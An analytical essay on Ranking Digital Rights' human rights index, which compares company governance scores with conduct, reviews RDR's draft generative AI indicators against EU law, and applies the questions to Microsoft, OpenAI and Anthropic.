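The index barely reflects the loss of independent assessment when a company leaves GNI. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) found that leaving weakened Vodafone's disclosures on due diligence and stakeholder engagement, but the company's governance score fell by only three points. MTN rose to second place among the telecoms in the same edition in which RDR criticized its exit. RDR gave Telefónica 80% for governance, while noting that the company had published no evidence of extra engagement to make up for leaving. The loss of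 independent assessment matters more than a three-point drop suggests to a reader judging due diligence on government demands.

Membership does not guarantee good conduct, however. In response to legal action, Telenor admitted that after the 2021 coup in Myanmar it had given the military junta call logs and location data of suspected political opponents. Ndiwalana credits Norway's legal system with helping to uncover this.

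### Can a company score well on paperwork alone?

The main objection to the index is that a company can improve its score by publishing policies without changing how it treats users. Governance scores are especially open to this, because describing a board's duties is easier than resisting a government.

The Chinese platforms fit the pattern. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the most progress of all the companies in 2025, mostly on governance. But Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech* (2025) points out that they remained silent on government demands to restrict content and accounts or hand over user data. Their averages for "government demands" were 16%, 13% and 12%, including the credit all three earned on G4a for assessing government rules. China's censorship laws may explain the silence, but the governance gains don't show how the companies respond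 to the state.

Ranking Digital Rights found a similar split among the telecoms in 2026. Most of their measurable progress was in governance, and they did not improve comparably in areas where users are directly exposed to harm. None of the 12 published data on the content or accounts they restricted under their own rules. Only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor disclosed how many network shutdown demands they had received, and Ndiwalana reports that overall transparency about shutdowns was worse than in 2022.

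These comparisons are between one kind of disclosure and another, so they don't directly show that companies with good governance scores behave badly. Cases in which outsiders learned what a company did are better evidence. Meta tied for first place among the platforms on governance in 2022, soon after the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents. Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta Platforms, Inc* describes them as proof that the company routinely broke or ignored its own rules, especially outside the United States. MTN received a near-perfect score in 2026 for disclosing how it handles government demands for data, yet it has consistently left out the surveillance demands its Iranian subsidiary receives. MTN says its 49% stake does not let it influence management there. Ndiwalana concedes that transparency scores "can be misleading when decontextualized".

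RDR replies that transparency is "the foundation for accountability". The Haugen case partly supports this, because it is easier to show that a company broke its rules if the rules are public. RDR also limits credit for vague promises. When Meta complained in 2022 about its score on human rights in AI, RDR answered that it had given partial credit because Meta said human rights "guide" its work without explicitly committing to them. But the Myanmar case shows that disclosure is not enough. Outsiders also need courts, regulators or independent assessors who can obtain what a company chooses not to publish.

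X's disclosure and conduct worsened together. As its score fell, the company eliminated its human rights team and complied with a larger share of government demands, according to Ranking Digital Rights. One company can't establish a general link, but a sudden loss of disclosure is a good reason to check whether a company's practices have changed.

Evidence that the ranking itself changes conduct is weaker. RDR told Meta that in 2015 none of the ranked companies published data on what they restricted for breaking their own rules, but that by 2022 platforms that did not were becoming the exception. This is a real change in reporting, though not necessarily in how fairly platforms treat users. On a London School of Economics blog, contributors who had ranked companies on another issue argued that relative scores had stirred competition and produced "major leaps in progress" by 2012, but they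 were judging the effect of their own ranking. Outside RDR, *The politics of internet freedom rankings* examines who stands to gain from how such rankings define internet freedom.

Zhang attributes the Chinese companies' gains mainly to pressure from investors and regulators, although Alibaba and Baidu also gave RDR feedback for the first time. RDR suggests that EU reporting rules may have encouraged the telecoms' governance gains, since they emphasize board oversight and risk management. The EU loosened those rules in early 2026, so companies that improved their disclosures because of them now have less reason to continue.

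## Using the same questions to judge AI developers

RDR has not scored OpenAI or Anthropic, because its index covers large platforms and telecom companies. In 2023 it planned a separate scorecard for consumer services such as ChatGPT, and the drafts show how it would adapt its due diligence questions to generative AI.

### The 2023 drafts

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) started with general norms. Its *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* (2023) calls on companies to commit to respecting the rights of both users and non-users, and to make specific positions at every level responsible for that commitment. It also calls for regular human rights impact assessments and remedy for harm to users.

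The draft indicators followed in Ranking Digital Rights' *Call for Feedback* (2023). RDR listed 29 areas in which generative AI services should have disclosures or policies, and wrote new indicators for 17 of them. It thought its 58 existing indicators already covered the other 12:

- human rights governance and management oversight
- rules for advertising
- outside requests to restrict content or accounts (two areas)
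- user privacy, including government access to user data (six areas)
- baseline security and data breaches (two areas)

Board oversight would therefore have stayed under the existing standards, while impact assessment and remedy got new questions.

The new indicator on impact assessment, A1, has six elements. Four match G4d and cover risks to expression, privacy and non-discrimination, and whether assessments are regular. The other two concern the foundation model, the large general-purpose model that powers a service. RDR wants the service to give access to an explanation of how the model's provider assesses its impacts. If the provider is another company, the service should also explain how it checked that those assessments were adequate. This matters because many companies build products on models they didn't train and can't fully inspect.

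A1 leaves out G4d's elements on further evaluation, senior executives and external assurance. M3, an indicator on auditing, covers outside checks instead. It gives companies credit for third-party red teaming, where outsiders try to make a system fail or misbehave. M3 is stricter than G4d about publication because it has elements for releasing the results of internal assessments and outside audits, though not in full.

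The preliminary standards from June called for a commitment to modify or terminate projects that were likely to cause harm, but A1, from October, has no element on this. Although another indicator covers steps to reduce bias, for risks to privacy or expression a company could get full marks on A1 by describing its assessments and then release the product regardless of what they found.

The remedy indicator, A2, covers complaints from users. RDR listed non-consensual pornography among the risks of generative AI, but a person depicted in such an image may never have used the service that produced it. A company could meet every element of A2 without offering that person a way to complain. In its standards on appeals, RDR included suspended accounts but dropped refused prompts, reasoning that a mistaken suspension is much more likely than a mistaken refusal to damage a user's freedom of expression.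 It still wanted companies to publish data on refusals.

*Introducing RDR's Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, by Rogoff, Crabbe-Field and Nabors, promised the scorecard for late 2023. In July 2023, *Provide Feedback on RDR's Draft Generative AI Accountability Indicators* said it would come "soon", and the page still said so in May 2026. There is no sign that RDR ever published it. When RDR announced its independence in April 2026, it promised a new program on "transparency, power, and partnerships" among generative AI companies. No results from the program seem to have appeared by December 2026, so anyone who wants to judge an AI developer by RDR's standards has to apply the questions themselves.

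### How the questions compare with EU law

Two EU laws contain duties that resemble G4d. The Digital Services Act (2022) regulates online platforms and search engines. The EU AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to their risk, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

| | RDR's G4d | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 37 | AI Act, Article 27 |
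|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Companies that RDR ranks, voluntarily | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once the European Commission designates them | Public bodies and private providers of public services that use certain high-risk systems; anyone using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
| Which rights | Expression and information, privacy, non-discrimination | All rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, plus risks to elections, public health and other interests | All fundamental rights |
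| When | On a regular schedule | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on these risks | Before first use, with updates when relevant facts change |
| What follows | Further evaluation of concerns; senior executives consider the results | The company must mitigate the risks | The assessment must set out what to do if harm occurs, including complaint mechanisms |
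| Who checks | An outside assurer, preferably accredited | An independent auditor, every year, and the Commission as regulator | A market surveillance authority receives the results; no independent audit |
| What the public sees | A description of the process | Reports on the assessment, mitigation and audit, minus confidential parts | No general duty to publish; public authorities register a summary in an EU database, part of which is closed |

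The Digital Services Act is the more demanding of the two, and the reports published under it are better evidence than a G4d score because they show which risks a platform identified, what it did about them and where the auditor disagreed. But the Act applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot itself or a service that includes it.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act places the duty on the organization that uses a system. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI has to make the assessment, but the developer that sold it the model does not. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which can include serious effects on fundamental rights.

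Article 27 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could keep using an older credit-scoring system for years without assessing it under Article 27. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so national governments may be able to ask for more, at least from public bodies.

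The same regulation lets organizations reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment to meet their Article 27 duty. This saves work but could weaken the result. In a note for the European Commission's research ethics team, described in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the legal expert Alessandro Mantelero argues that data protection assessments in practice pay limited attention to other rights. RDR's scoring has a similar weakness, as América Móvil's partial credit on G4d showed.

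Mantelero's method also avoids a problem with RDR's averages. An assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of repairing the damage. The assessor doesn't combine the ratings, so a low risk to privacy can't offset a high risk of discrimination. In G4d, by contrast, good disclosure on privacy can make up for no disclosure on discrimination. Mantelero's note is advice for researchers seeking EU funding, not official guidance on the AI Act.

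Outside EU law, the Council of Europe's HUDERIA (2024) is a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It starts with an analysis of the system's context and ends with a mitigation plan. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, updated in 2023, extend its due diligence recommendations to the development, sale and use of technology.

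### Did RDR influence these laws?

RDR finalized G4d two years before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act and four years before it adopted the AI Act. RDR said its generative AI standards were meant to "inspire future regulation", and Rogoff and colleagues suggested that future EU rules should require companies to publish figures on refused prompts.

A common origin explains the resemblance at least as well as borrowing does, so none of this shows that lawmakers took anything from RDR. RDR built its questions on the UN Guiding Principles, and Rijo reports that Mantelero traces impact assessment from those principles to the AI Act. The same background includes a 2020 Council of Europe recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, which also called for impact assessments.

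### Trying the questions on Microsoft

Microsoft has published more than most companies about how it assesses AI. Its Responsible AI Standard (2022) sets internal rules for all the AI systems the company builds, and its first Responsible AI Transparency Report (2024) describes how the company applies those rules to generative AI. The marks below are the author's illustration, not an RDR score, and are based only on those two documents.

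| G4d element | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expression and information | Partial | A possible threat to human rights triggers extra review, but the standard has no separate goal for expression |
| 2. Privacy | Partial | Generative AI products go through privacy reviews, but the standard mainly requires compliance with Microsoft's own privacy rules |
| 3. Discrimination | Partial | Teams have to look for worse performance or unfair outcomes for particular groups, under the heading of "fairness" |
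| 4. Further evaluation | Yes | Sensitive uses go to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for more oversight |
| 5. Senior executives | Partial | Reviewers have to approve the assessment, but the standard doesn't say that they must be senior executives |
| 6. Regular schedule | Yes | Teams update each assessment at least once a year |
| 7. External assurance | None | Neither document describes an outside check of the impact assessments |
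| 8. Accredited assurer | None | As above |

Two full and four partial answers give 50%, the same score AT&T received in 2026. The third mark is the most debatable. In 2025, RDR's researchers found no disclosure from Microsoft on discrimination risks, even though the 2022 standard was public. They may have wanted an explicit reference to discrimination, or a clearer link to the services they were scoring. If that mark were "none", the score would fall to 44%.

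Microsoft publishes its assessment template, which shows what its teams have to consider. Outsiders can't see the completed assessment for a product such as Copilot, its AI assistant, or whether the findings changed the product.

Microsoft is typical in this. The World Benchmarking Alliance's 2026 findings on AI reported that 38% of major tech companies published AI principles and that none published the results of human rights impact assessments. RDR's draft M3 would at least have marked companies down for withholding those results.

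### OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest equivalents to human rights due diligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are system cards and frameworks for severe risks, though these differ from it in kind. System cards report test results for a new model, and the companies usually publish them when they release it. The 2025 versions of the frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, cover dangers such as help with building biological weapons and give senior leaders a role in deciding whether safeguards are good enough for release.

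Such documents would do well for process on several of the eight questions, because the companies test each major model, investigate worrying results further, involve their leadership and let outside groups test some models. But G4d's first three elements are about expression, privacy and discrimination, which a system card covers only in part, for example through tests for biased answers or for refusals of harmless requests. Such tests measure how a model behaves. A human rights impact assessment would also look at who uses the product and which groups it might harm, and would involve consulting them.

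A researcher could reasonably give partial credit for bias testing under element 3, but it would be a mistake to give credit for a biological weapons evaluation under element 1 or 2, however thorough the evaluation. It would be hard to justify more than partial credit on element 7 for outside testing of a model, because such testing is not external assurance of a human rights assessment.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is more useful than RDR's index for comparing these developers with one another. It scores 13 AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on what they disclose about their models and how people use them. Meta and Alibaba both finished in the bottom half, although in RDR's index that same year Meta led the platforms on governance and Alibaba had made large gains. Evidently, a company can score well on general human rights governance without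 being open about its AI models. The Stanford index doesn't measure due diligence, though, and a developer could describe its training data in detail without having assessed the risks to people's rights.

### What the questions leave out

RDR wrote its drafts for services that produce text or still images for the general public. Since then, companies have released AI agents, which can take actions, use other services and delegate tasks to other agents. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) summarizes the concerns of Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. A user may agree at the start to let an agent read some data without foreseeing what it will later open or infer. Agents also change as they accumulate memory and gain access to new tools, so a single assessment soon goes out of date. RDR's element on regular assessments helps only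 a little, because a major change can come a month after an annual review. Article 27 suits agents better because it requires an assessment to be updated when the facts change.

Wisniak is especially worried about policing and immigration enforcement, because the most autonomous uses there tend to target the people least able to push back. The draft indicators cover only consumer services, so they wouldn't apply to these systems. A developer could score well for its chatbot while selling the underlying model to a police force. Article 27 covers many public-sector uses, but it puts the duty on the police force, not the developer.

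The drafts are also lenient about training data. RDR has long held that companies should get people's explicit consent before training algorithms on their personal information. It kept that standard for the extra training a company does to build its service, but lowered it for the foundation model because most developers could not meet it with data collected from across the web. A service can get full credit if the model's provider clearly explains why it was unable to seek consent. Amnesty International's *Enormous Data Pipelines Powering Major Generative AI Systems* (2026), however, calls these systems unlawful by design because companies build them through mass invasions of privacy. If Amnesty is right, RDR would be giving full credit for a clear explanation of a rights violation.

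The drafts still exclude labour and environmental rights, which Rogoff and colleagues described as outside RDR's expertise. For AI, this leaves out the data workers who label training material and review disturbing content, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

RDR left out existential risk for a different reason. Rogoff and colleagues called it hypothetical, though not completely far-fetched, and argued that it was drawing attention away from harm people were already suffering. The argument still has supporters, including Domino and Weedon (2026), who write in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that treating AI risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy. They were responding to the leaders of frontier AI companies, who by September 2026 were publicly warning about loss of control and human extinction.

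The case for leaving out severe risks is weaker than it was in 2023, now that the companies building the systems take them seriously. Leaving them out also fits poorly with the principles RDR builds on. The UN guide to those principles ranks risks mainly by severity, and few harms to human rights could be more severe than mass loss of life. Domino and Weedon's concern is a good reason to assess discrimination and surveillance as well, but not to ignore catastrophic risks. Someone judging OpenAI or Anthropic would need to use both RDR's questions and the companies' safety frameworks, because neither covers the other's subject.
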